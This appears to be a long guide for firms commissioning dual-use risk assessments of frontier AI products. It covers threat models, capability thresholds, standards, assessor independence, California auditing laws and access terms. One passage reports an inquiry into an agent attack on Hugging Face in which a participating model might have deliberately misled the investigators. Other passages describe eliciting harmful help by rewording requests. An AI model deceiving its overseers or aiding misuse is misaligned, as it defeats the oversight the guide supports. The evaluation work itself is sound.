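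The threat model also needs a baseline for measuring uplift. The technician could probably buy access to the same model directly from the developer, with its ordinary filter. Compared with that access, the company's product adds the planning software, the relaxed filter and the contents of its method library. If the baseline is instead a textbook and a search engine, the product also adds the frontier model itself. The scope should include both comparisons because they can produce very different estimates of uplift.

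Clients are unlikely to find a suitable ready-made threat model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on its prompts, tools and surrounding systems. It adds that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios.

### Recording the configuration

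The scope must describe the product in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it, so a brand name is not enough. Developers often offer an alias that automatically moves to a newer version, so the client should record the full version identifier and keep the product on that version during testing. The scope should also list the standing instructions given to the model, any fine-tuning, the data it can search, the tools it can call, the filters, the kinds of user, and who keeps the logs and for how long.

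Filters need particular care because a developer can sell one model with two levels of protection. For example, Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 but has more permissive safeguards in sensitive domains, and Anthropic offers it directly only to vetted customers. An assessment of one product therefore can't simply stand in for an assessment of the other.

Sometimes the model that answers isn't the one the client chose. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the earlier Fable 5 passed a "sometimes comically" wide range of biology questions to an older model, Opus 4.8. If the laboratory assistant ran on Fable 5, much of its biology might come from Opus 4.8 under the ordinary filter, but perhaps not under a relaxed one. An assessor who recorded only "Fable 5" could attribute the answers to the wrong model.

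### Deciding what would change the decision

Before testing, the client should write down which decision the assessment will inform, who will make that decision, and which results would change it. Otherwise, the client may be tempted to explain away an unwelcome result just before launch. If no result would change the plan, the assessment's purpose is to reassure customers, and the assessor should know that.

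The company is deciding whether to connect the planning software for all 400 laboratories. It could agree in advance that, if the software clearly improves performance on the bottleneck tasks, it will connect the software only for laboratories whose users it has vetted. It also needs a rule for inconclusive results, which are common in small tests. A reasonable rule would be to launch the assistant without the planning software until there is better evidence.

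A rule can refer to a capability threshold or to the level of risk, and a model can cross the threshold while the risk remains low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which concerns AI research and not weapons, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A client that had promised to act "if the model proves dangerous" would not know whether that finding required it to act.

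### Thresholds in developers' frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI both set capability thresholds but word them differently. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Its threshold for non-novel weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 in its model documentation, concerns the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds". A model reaches CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing them.

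OpenAI's levels come from its Preparedness Framework. The definitions below follow the edition of April 2025.

| Level | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | Significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Replace scarce experts, so that a well-resourced team could design and use novel chemical or biological weapons with potential for catastrophic harm |
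| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Give people with a basic relevant background meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with connected equipment, make a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
| OpenAI High, cyber | Remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws |
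| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |

CB-1 and OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry are similar, since both concern relative novices and known weapons. CB-2 is narrower than it looks, because Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, weapons with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, and skills that perhaps a few hundred people possess. Its baseline is a team with, for instance, only the best AI of 2023, while the baseline for OpenAI's High level is the tools of 2021. Neither comparison shows how much a product adds to what customers can buy today.

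The frameworks also leave gaps. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber misuse, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets one for radiological or nuclear weapons. In September 2026, OpenAI rated a model, Astra, Critical for cyber for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". That condition matters to a deploying firm because the firm may supply those tools.

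A report should name the version of any threshold it uses. Anthropic revised CB-2 in May 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on the change. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. "Below Critical" could therefore mean something different in a year.

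Thresholds are mainly useful to a deploying firm because they indicate which safeguards the developer considers necessary. Anthropic's thresholds now indicate this less clearly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy tied each capability level to required protections and committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't provide them. Under the current version, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections for CB-1. It recommends that every developer at that level make "a strong argument" that users won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, but it doesn't unconditionally commit to following this recommendation itself. A firm that relies on Anthropic's protections therefore has to read the argument Anthropic makes for them.

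### NIST and ISO

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance on process that covers any kind of AI. Version 1.0 dates from January 2023. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, organisations should specify why they are developing a system, what it must do, who has a stake in it and which features of its setting matter. These are good scoping questions, but the framework sets no level of danger at which a firm must stop. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to revise the document, so a contract should cite the version number.

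NIST's generative AI profile, AI 600-1 (July 2024), applies the framework to systems that produce text, images or code. It lists twelve risks, including access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and suggests actions for each. A firm can use the list to check that it hasn't forgotten a domain.

AI 800-1 is the most relevant of the three because it deals specifically with the misuse of dual-use models. NIST issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. The second draft has more on chemical, biological and cyber misuse and on companies other than the original developer. A client should call AI 800-1 a draft unless NIST's website lists a final version, and should be wary of a supplier that claims to certify compliance with it. The guidance would make an assessment more orderly, but two competent assessors could follow it and still disagree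 about whether the laboratory assistant is safe to launch.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for an organisation's AI management system. A certifier examines whether the company has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses risks and corrects its mistakes, but doesn't test what a model can do. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the standard mainly addresses narrow AI systems, which do one kind of task. The certificate has some value for a dual-use assessment, because a company that controls changes carefully is less likely to swap the model without telling its assessor.

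The laboratory-assistant company would do best to use the developer's thresholds to interpret the developer's evidence, and to use AI 800-1 as a checklist for its own work. It can leave ISO certification until a customer asks for it.

### Relying on the developer's assessment

A deploying firm can seldom repeat a developer's biology testing, so it can start from the developer's findings and assess what its own tools, data, customers and changes to safeguards add to the risk. There is no settled standard for dividing the work this way.

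The firm should first check how far the developer's findings apply. Anthropic promises that its risk reports will describe the threat models, the evidence for each covered model, the safeguards and the remaining risk. But it publishes these reports every three to six months, and each covers the models in place on a stated date. A newer model may have only a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests.

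The wording of a finding matters too. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 abilities and fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. This last finding is more relevant to a firm using a relaxed filter, because the developer's assurances about ordinary customers depend partly on the ordinary filter.

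Outside criticism can help a firm that has no biologists. *Review of the CB risk determination*, posted on the forum LessWrong, examined the public evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2. The reviewers pointed out that this conclusion depended on labour-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test for CB-2 they knew of dated from the May 2026 system card for Opus 4.8. An older test can still be good, but it can't distinguish between recent models if they all score near the top.

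After that, the firm has to deal with what it has added:

- **Tools.** The assessor compares the assistant's performance with and without the planning software.
- **Data.** A specialist looks through the company's method library for material that would be hard to find elsewhere. Customers' uploads need separate treatment, because one laboratory's documents must not appear in another's answers.
- **Customers.** Genuine laboratories have trained staff and equipment that a random member of the public lacks. That makes most requests more innocent and a malicious one more dangerous.
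- **Safeguards.** The assessor sends the same requests through the developer's ordinary filter and through the company's arrangement, and compares what gets through.

A small difference in each comparison doesn't make the product safe, since the underlying model may already carry a substantial risk. Anthropic's policy addresses the same problem among developers by committing the company to say when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk already posed by rival models. A deploying firm should ask its assessor to judge both the total risk and how much the product adds to it, because otherwise every firm could excuse itself by pointing to the others.

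### The one-page scope

The company's scope could read as follows. A restricted annex for the assessor's specialists would hold the technical detail.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to connect the planning software for all 400 laboratories in March 2027; the chief operating officer decides |
| Product | Assistant release 1.0 on one fixed model version, with planning software; no fine-tuning, code execution or control of machines |
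| Safeguards | Developer's biology filter relaxed; company filter on; logs kept for 30 days; staff review flagged conversations |
| Users | About 4,000 people; company verifies laboratories, managers create accounts |
| Data | Company's method library; each customer's own uploads |
| Biological threat model | Technician with basic training and a genuine account; disguises a harmful project as research; lacks practical know-how; could release a known pathogen |
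| Chemical threat model | Outsider with basic training and a stolen password; seeks a workable plan from published material; can't correct errors in it; could poison many people |
| Other domains | Cyber: review developer's evidence and check limits on tools. Radiological and nuclear: review only |
| Developer's evidence | Current system card and latest risk report, after checking version, date and safeguards |
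| New tests | Finished product with and without planning software; relaxed and ordinary filters |
| Results that change the plan | Clear gain from planning software: vetted laboratories only. Harmful material passes only under the relaxed arrangement: restore the ordinary filter. Inconclusive: launch without planning software |
| Reassess if | The model, tools, filters or type of customer change, or the software begins to operate machines |

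The last entry could soon apply. OpenAI's definition of Critical already includes a model that makes a biological threat by itself using connected equipment. Suppliers' terms may also change. Anthropic's usage policy from November 2026 requires a qualified person to watch an AI agent's autonomous actions on hardware and stop them if necessary, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?*.

### Two scoping errors

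#### Testing a different version

Suppose the assessor tests the assistant in January on a mid-sized model, and in February the company switches to the developer's most capable one because customers want better answers. The product name stays the same, but the risks can change a lot. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who otherwise couldn't develop chemical or biological weapons, while it treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities. A report on an assistant running on Sonnet 5 would be nearly useless for one running on Mythos 5.

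The company doesn't have to repeat the full assessment for every model update. The Frontier Model Forum describes relative assessments, in which a developer compares a new model with one it has already assessed. If the new model scores consistently lower on relevant tests, or about the same with the same safeguards in place, the earlier conclusion may carry over. If the new model is clearly better at biology, the assessor should repeat the tests that support the launch decision, and the contract should specify who pays for them.

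#### Leaving out the tools

Testing the assistant in an ordinary chat window may be easier, but it can miss help that the deployed product gives. Suppose the assistant produces plausible plans in the chat window with missing steps, and a novice can't see what is wrong. The assessor concludes that the bottleneck remains. In the deployed product, however, the planning software returns a list of errors, and the assistant revises the plan repeatedly until the software accepts it. The user has then received the troubleshooting that the threat model assumed was missing, which neither the chat model nor the planning software would have provided alone.

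This is a general problem with testing a model in isolation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that language models were essentially chat interfaces in 2023 but can now browse the web, run code and take many steps on their own, and that each advance brought new risks. The assessor needs a private copy of the whole product, with the planning software connected and harmless tasks that require the same kind of troubleshooting. If the company can't supply that copy, the report should state on its first page that it covers only the chat assistant, and the company shouldn't use the report to approve the planning software.

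## Choosing an assessor: skills, independence and accreditation

A client can't yet rely on a licence or certificate to find a competent dual-use assessor, so it has to look at the people on the team and at who pays them. Two new California laws will regulate parts of this market, but their main deadlines fall in 2028 and 2029. The laboratory-assistant company wants to launch its planning software before then, in March 2027.

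### The skills a team needs

The company needs to know whether the model would give a technician the practical know-how that most novices lack. That takes a biologist who can judge whether the model's advice would work in the lab. Without one, a team tends to judge answers by how well they are written. It may flag a confident plan that would fail at the first step, and overlook a short remark that fixes a fault a novice couldn't diagnose.

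The assessor's specialism has to match the threat model. A virologist can't be expected to judge a chemical synthesis, and attack code should be assessed by someone from offensive security, which involves breaking into systems with the owner's permission. Security testers can run the code on a private network to see whether it works, but nobody can safely check a plan for a dangerous pathogen by carrying it out. A biological assessment therefore depends more heavily on the judgement of a few people, and the client should know who they are.

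Elicitation is a tester's effort to get the best performance a model can give. A tester who asks each question once, in an ordinary chat window, may record a refusal or a muddled answer when a patient attacker might have got a good one by rewording the request, splitting it up or adding tools. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and a reader can't detect this from the score alone.

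Experimental design and statistics matter because the samples are usually small. Suppose that two of ten novices complete a harmless stand-in task without the planning software, and four of ten complete it with the software. Chance could easily produce that difference. Similarly, if the assistant refuses all 30 harmful requests in a test, it could still be answering nearly 10% of such requests at the usual 95% confidence level. A team without statistical training may present either result as a firm finding.

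Someone then has to connect the results to the client's decision. Safety engineers do this with a structured argument. They state a main claim, for instance that the planning software gives a novice no material help, and set out the evidence for each step towards it and the assumptions it depends on. A team of testers alone may report a virology test score and leave the chief operating officer to guess whether it is a reason to delay the launch.

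An assessment team needs audit skills. An auditor records the exact model version, keeps the evidence, chooses which logs to sample without the client's help, and checks that a filter described in a policy document is switched on. If nobody on the team does this, the client may be unable to show six months later which version of the product the results apply to.

A good biological assessment can also produce many information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if it became public. These include the test questions, the model's best answers and the specialists' corrections. If an assessor leaves this material on a shared drive, it could help an attacker more than the product would.

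#### Which skills are scarce

There is little public evidence on how assessors staff these roles. One source is the speaker list for the launch event of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of independent evaluators. The announced speakers were mostly research scientists and engineers from organisations such as Transluce, RAND and METR, and even the speaker from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio was a senior research engineer. This suggests that people who can run tests on models are easier to find in this field than people who can judge the science, although job titles don't show what the speakers studied and the speakers may not be representative of their organisations' staff.

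Domain experts are probably the hardest staff for an assessor to find. An assessor of novel-weapons risk has to recruit from much the same few hundred people whose skills Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns. Governments are short of specialists too, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) discusses how evaluators should set priorities when expertise is limited.

People who know both the laboratory work and how to get the best performance from a model are much harder to find than auditors or statisticians. Audit skills are widely available, and a client can hire a statistician for a few days to check a test design. A bid that is vague about who has both skills should therefore worry the client more than one that lacks an auditor.

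### AEF-1 and SecureBio's principles

The AI Evaluator Forum has a standard, AEF-1, for how independent evaluators should conduct themselves. SecureBio, a member that helped write AEF-1, has published an account of how it applies the standard, but other members could meet it differently.

The first heading is sufficient access and resources. SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, including the tools and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training. If SecureBio thinks its access was inadequate, it says so in its public report.

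To limit conflicts of interest, SecureBio never accepts funding that depends on the results of an assessment, and no developer may have organisational or financial control over its work. It asks some for-profit clients to cover the cost of an assessment and accepts no funding for other assessments. Its public reports state which arrangement applies.

SecureBio has analytic autonomy, which means it chooses the methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and wording of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication to point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove results for being unfavourable.

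Transparency about methods and results means that a reader can tell which evaluations SecureBio ran, with what tools and settings, on which configuration of the model and for how long. SecureBio also intends to disclose which of its tests are private, which it shares with collaborators and which are public.

The last heading is the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio withholds material that would be hazardous to publish. It decides what to withhold by checking the material against a set of biology requests that models should refuse, or by consulting people in universities, civil society and government. It notes in the report any redaction that materially affects the conclusions.

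The most useful practice that SecureBio adds, for a client, is keeping a private set of test tasks. A model can score well on a test because its training data included the questions, so SecureBio shares these tasks with nobody and regularly compares the model's scores on them with its scores on the shared tasks. If a model scored 80% on the shared tasks and 55% on the private ones, SecureBio would have reason to suspect that the model had learned the shared test. SecureBio also puts distinctive strings of text in its evaluations so that it can search for leaks, and gives developers only summary scores so that they can't train a model to pass particular tasks.

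These are good rules, and a client can copy most of them into a contract, but SecureBio is describing its own compliance with a standard it helped to write. The ban on payment by results is weaker than it looks, because an assessor on a fixed fee may still hope for the next contract. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both of California's new laws on AI auditors, told CalMatters that evaluators had told her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

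More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 calling for developers to use evaluators with full editorial control and to give several groups access at once. A developer gains less by dropping a critical assessor if others may find the same fault. Few deploying firms could afford several assessors, but a firm can ask a second specialist to review the first assessor's plan and conclusions.

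### California's two laws

Both laws date from 9 September 2026. SB 813 deals with designating expert organisations, and AB 1405 deals with registering auditors.

#### SB 813

SB 813 introduces a voluntary status, "independent verification organisation", for AI auditors that have shown the state they can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable methods for doing so. Under the enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the application requirements and criteria, and to develop procedures for suspending organisations that break the rules. The law sets no date for the first designations, although TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported that the state must certify such organisations by January 2028.

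An applicant will have to submit its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company being assessed. An assessor may accept payment from that company at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. Grounds for suspension include conflicts of interest, misleading reports and lapses in cybersecurity.

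A designated organisation must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on relevant changes in its governance and funding. The law doesn't require it to report the results of its assessments, so its annual report could be satisfactory even if it had approved every model it examined.

The legislature removed most of the reward for companies that volunteer to be assessed. An early version of the law would have given a developer a defence against claims for injury or damage if one of these bodies had certified its model. A later version replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a claimant could try to rebut. The enacted law lets a court treat an audit as relevant evidence but not as conclusive. This is better for victims but gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

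BSA, a software industry association, objected that policymakers should decide where independent verification is necessary before regulating the organisations that might do it. It also warned that designation could favour particular methods before the science has matured. Its members would bear some of the cost of any audits, but the warning is fair, because applicants in a field with few settled methods may propose whatever they think the agency already likes.

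#### AB 1405

Under AB 1405, the same agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The definition, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows its published safety framework would probably count, because California law requires the developer to follow it. No state law requires the laboratory-assistant company to test its planning software, so that test probably falls outside the definition.

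The rules for registered auditors are still a useful model for a private contract:

- An auditor may not examine work that it materially designed, built or operated for the client.
- Nobody may work on the audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit.
- Nobody on the audit may seek or accept a job with the client while it is under way.
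- The team as a whole must have the skills the audit needs, including specialist ones.
- The report must describe its own limitations, including gaps in the evidence or access.

An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law has no such ban, so a team member could accept an offer the day after signing the report. A client that wants to avoid suspicion that the prospect of a job influenced the audit can include the waiting period in its contract with the auditor.

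The law treats licensed accountants as a special case and counts them as meeting the rules on independence and competence if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards require competence, but no accountancy examination covers virology. In EY's *AI assessments* (2025), Lee White, the head of the International Federation of Accountants, writes that accountants are already equipped to evaluate systems, interpret data and apply consistent frameworks. White has an interest in accountants getting this work, but he describes audit practice fairly. The skills he lists don't include judging whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

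#### The governor's expert group

Governor Gavin Newsom also appointed a group of experts to recommend, in November 2026, whether California should require evaluators to work inside the companies that build the most powerful AI systems. He asked the same group whether the state should set standards for an adequate AI audit. The question about standards matters more to a client choosing an assessor, because SB 813 will allow the state to judge an organisation, but a good organisation can still do a poor assessment. Until California acts on the group's advice, clients will have to define an adequate assessment themselves.

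### Existing accreditation

None of the main schemes tests dual-use competence. ISO/IEC 42006 sets competence requirements for people who audit AI management systems, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Meeting them does not show that an auditor can elicit dangerous abilities from a model.

ForHumanity, a non-profit, trains and certifies AI auditors in ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity. Protecting an AI system from intruders, however, is different work from assessing its dual-use risk, which includes measuring how much the system would help an intruder. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026) covers buying AI systems and recommends expert oversight throughout, so it may help a firm that has not yet chosen a model.

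Government institutes have produced more relevant guidance. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union, published a best-practice document for outside evaluators. A client could ask a bidder which parts it follows, but would have to rely on the bidder's answer because the network doesn't license evaluators.

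The laws that will create demand for auditors don't fill this gap. A large consultancy could meet the Illinois requirement on expertise by subcontracting. A column in The Korea Times (2026) praised the Illinois law but asked who would perform the audits. The Illinois audits begin in January 2028, up to a year before California has to open its registry.

The lack of standards also affects deploying firms. *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, reports that the businesses using AI that Fathom spoke to were doing impressive work, but largely from scratch and without shared standards or outside verification. Fathom has a solution to promote, but its description fits the laboratory-assistant company reasonably well. For now, a bidder's past reports and named specialists are better evidence than any certificate.

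### The cost of METR's inquiry

METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face shows how hard it is to separate an assessor from the company it examines. According to TNW, METR took no fee, but the inquiry used about $400,000 of free credits that OpenAI supplied for its models.

METR needed the credits because about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, too many for people to read in the time available. The investigators used one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the reading, and the work took six days instead of the planned two. The credits came to less than $6 a message, which isn't extravagant for a close reading. But the total was large for a small organisation, at about 3% of the contributions METR received in 2024.

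The choice of model was a bigger problem than the money, because a version of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack and the investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge criticised the field for using flawed tools to make up for too little human time.

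The credits evidently didn't prevent the inquiry from producing a damaging public account of OpenAI's systems. But OpenAI could have limited the inquiry by supplying fewer credits, without asking METR to change what it wrote. A client that supplies model usage should agree a generous amount before the work starts and let the assessor spend it without approval. If the assessor needs AI to read the evidence, it should also check a sample by hand and, where it can, use a model from a different developer.

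### The credit-rating objection

Many proposals for AI oversight rely on private assessors that compete for business. In Fathom's version, set out in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, government sets outcome-based safety standards, and licensed organisations compete to verify whether AI systems meet them. Companies volunteer for verification in return for a trusted signal and clearer legal treatment.

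In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, the policy analyst Keller Scholl expects this competition to lower standards. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks packaged loans together and paid an agency to rate the package. If an analyst thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could take it to a more lenient agency. An agency that refused the top rating lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the survival of the agencies that gave them. Government certification of the agencies didn't prevent this.

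Scholl expects AI verifiers to behave in the same way, meeting the minimum standard as quickly and cheaply as they can. Customers won't necessarily stop them. Someone who buys a building wants strict fire inspections because a fire would destroy their own property, but some buyers of AI may prefer a lenient verifier because much of the harm from a misused model would fall on other people.

Research on the ratings crisis gives Scholl some support. In *Ratings Reform*, the law professor John Coffee (2011) compared two explanations for inflated ratings. One is that bond issuers paid for the ratings. The other is that rules obliged investors to use ratings from approved agencies, which protected those agencies from competition. After reviewing the evidence, Coffee favoured the first explanation.

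The bond-market analogy is weaker in California because SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire a designated organisation. A developer has less need to shop for a lenient assessor when it can go without one. The danger grows once a law or a large customer demands a certificate. The laboratory-assistant company's managers could face conflicting incentives, since a tough assessor would help them find out whether the planning software is safe, but a lenient one would make it easier to satisfy the hospital group.

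#### What supporters answer

Fathom's main answer is to separate the company that builds the system, the organisation that tests it and the government that sets the standard, and to let government withdraw a verifier's licence. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University also argue that, under the present arrangement, the public knows about the hacking incidents of summer 2026 only because the companies involved chose to disclose them (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). An imperfect verifier could still find things that a company would have kept quiet.

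That is a good argument for outside scrutiny, but it doesn't address Scholl's point about who chooses and pays the verifier. The threat of losing a licence would resolve that problem if regulators could spot a lenient verifier in time. In bond markets, defaults eventually exposed the bad ratings, but catastrophic misuse is so rare that a careless verifier could go for years without an obvious failure.

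Fathom's proposal draws on the theory of licensed private regulators that Hadfield and Clark developed in *Regulatory Markets*. Scholl notes that their private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer, while Fathom's verifier can threaten little except withdrawing certification, and would lose a customer by doing so.

Another supporter, the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, told California legislators that independent experts could keep up with changing technology while the state decided what outcomes it wanted. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analysed an earlier draft of the law, quotes this view alongside that of the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, which called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". The business groups were opposing an auditing bill at the time,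 but an opinion article by a member of Fathom, Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, partly agrees with them, admitting that the science is nowhere near what serious oversight needs.

Fathom may have its own interest. *SB 813*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 2025 draft, called Fathom "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", the draft's name for a private certifying body. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no corporate donations, including from AI developers.

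### Comparing the ways to pay

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who shares the worry about bond ratings, wants companies and governments to pool money for evaluators. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic also calls for government or pooled funding, so that evaluators can stay financially independent of any one developer. Its own arrangement with Accenture doesn't yet follow that proposal.

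Grants are another source of money. In a 2025 call for proposals on AI evaluation, Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $200,000 to $5 million, lasting six months to two years. The credits for METR's six-day inquiry would have used up two of the smallest grants.

| Arrangement | Example or supporter | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client pays an assessor it chose | Anthropic and Accenture; permitted by SB 813 | Any firm can arrange it quickly | Assessor may go easy to win the next contract |
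| No fee, but client supplies model usage | METR's inquiry | Assessor earns nothing from the client | Client can limit the work by limiting usage |
| Donations and grants | METR; Open Philanthropy | Assessor can afford to lose access to a client | Donors choose the priorities, and few will fund a private product test |
| Pooled money | Siegel-Singh; Anthropic | No single company controls the income | Companies may still choose their own assessor |
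| Government money | Anthropic's framework | Company doesn't pay the assessor | Budgets and priorities can change with the government |
| Random assignment | Reformers of credit ratings | Company can't shop for a lenient assessor | Better work doesn't win more business |

Paying assessors from a pooled fund removes the direct payment from developer to assessor, but if each developer still picks its assessor, an assessor that wants work still has to be acceptable to developers. Random assignment removes that choice, but Scholl points out that it also removes the competition that is supposed to improve the science. After the financial crisis, American reformers considered having an independent body select rating agencies. The plan failed because it was hard to measure which agencies performed well. A body that assigned dual-use assessors would have the same trouble, with far fewer past failures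 to learn from.

A deploying firm can't set up a national pool, but on a smaller scale it can let someone else choose the assessor it pays. The laboratory-assistant company could draw up a list of qualified bidders and let the hospital group choose one. The company would pay a fixed fee, in instalments tied to completed work, and the assessor would send its report to the board and the hospital group at the same time. The assessor would then gain little by pleasing the managers who want to launch. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because the hospital group may also want the product badly enough to be lenient.

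### Questions for bidders

A client should ask for written answers and attach them to the contract. Some weaknesses are easy to repair, for instance by adding a statistician, but the answers below indicate problems that an extra specialist won't fix.

| Question | Answer that should disqualify the bidder |
|---|---|
| Who will do the work, and what have they done in the field our threat model covers? | It won't name them before signing, or it offers a general AI expert for a biological threat |
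| How will you get the model's best performance? | It will run a standard set of questions once, at default settings |
| How large a difference could your test detect? | It will decide what counts as a meaningful result after seeing the data |
| How will you turn scores into a judgement about our launch? | It promises in advance that the product will pass |
| Does any payment depend on the result? | Yes, including a bonus for a favourable report |
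| What else do you sell to us, or to the developer of our model? | It built the safeguards it would test, or won't disclose its other contracts |
| Who controls the methods and conclusions? | The client's managers can approve or rewrite the findings |
| Could the model have seen your test questions in training? | It has never checked |
| Where will you keep hazardous material, and who can see it? | On ordinary shared storage, or in full in the client's copy of the report |
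| What does your accreditation cover? | It presents a certificate for management systems as proof of dual-use competence |

Suppose the laboratory-assistant company receives two bids. The first is from a large consultancy with certified auditors, good project managers and a low price. But the consultancy designed the company's biology filter, and it proposes to test the filter with staff who have no laboratory experience. The company should reject the bid, because even if the consultancy agreed to hire a biologist, it would still be assessing its own work.

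The second bidder is a small biosecurity non-profit. It names two experienced biologists and an engineer who has tested several frontier models, and it keeps a private set of troubleshooting tasks. It has no chemist or statistician, and it charges more. The company can hire this bidder for the biological work, pay a statistician to review the design, and find a chemist for the chemical threat model. If it can't find a suitable chemist before March, it should treat the chemical result as inconclusive and, under the rule it set in advance, launch the assistant without the planning software.

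## Agreeing access, security and the right to publish

The biosecurity non-profit that the laboratory-assistant company hires can judge only what the company and the model's developer let it see. Before testing starts, the contract has to settle what the assessor can see, how it will protect that material and what it may publish. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced terms for outside assessors in autumn 2026, and the arguments about those terms show which clauses matter most.

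### What each level of access can support

| Access | Conclusion it can support | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | A customer can get this harmful help from the product | What could a more skilled attacker get? |
| Model with safeguards off | The model could give this help to someone who got past its safeguards | How hard is it to get past them? |
| Internal test records | The developer's conclusions do, or don't, follow from its evidence | Are the records complete? |
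| Staff interviews | Staff ran the tests and made decisions in this way | Do the records bear this out? |
| Embedded work | Monitoring and controls work, or fail, in daily use | What happens in the parts nobody examined? |

One successful attempt through a public interface proves that a customer can get harmful help. Refusals are weaker evidence, because even a hundred of them reveal little about what a more patient attacker could get. The assessor also can't tell whether a model that refuses would be able to help. Most outside assessments still rely on public information and publicly available products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from researchers at more than 20 organisations.

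An assessor can measure a model's dual-use abilities directly when the safeguards are off, as they were in the outside tests of GPT-5. In 2025 OpenAI gave UK AISI versions of its models with some protections lifted, along with internal policy documents and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. An assessor with only the public product would have had to break each protection before testing what it blocked. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*, a trade summary of OpenAI's own account, credits UK AISI with more than a dozen vulnerability reports.

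An assessor with access to internal records can check a developer's argument without repeating the tests. For its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. For an earlier review, METR also interviewed key employees. An assessor who reads only the records a developer selects can spot a weak inference but probably not a missing test. Interviews help because an engineer may mention a test that nobody thought to include in those records.

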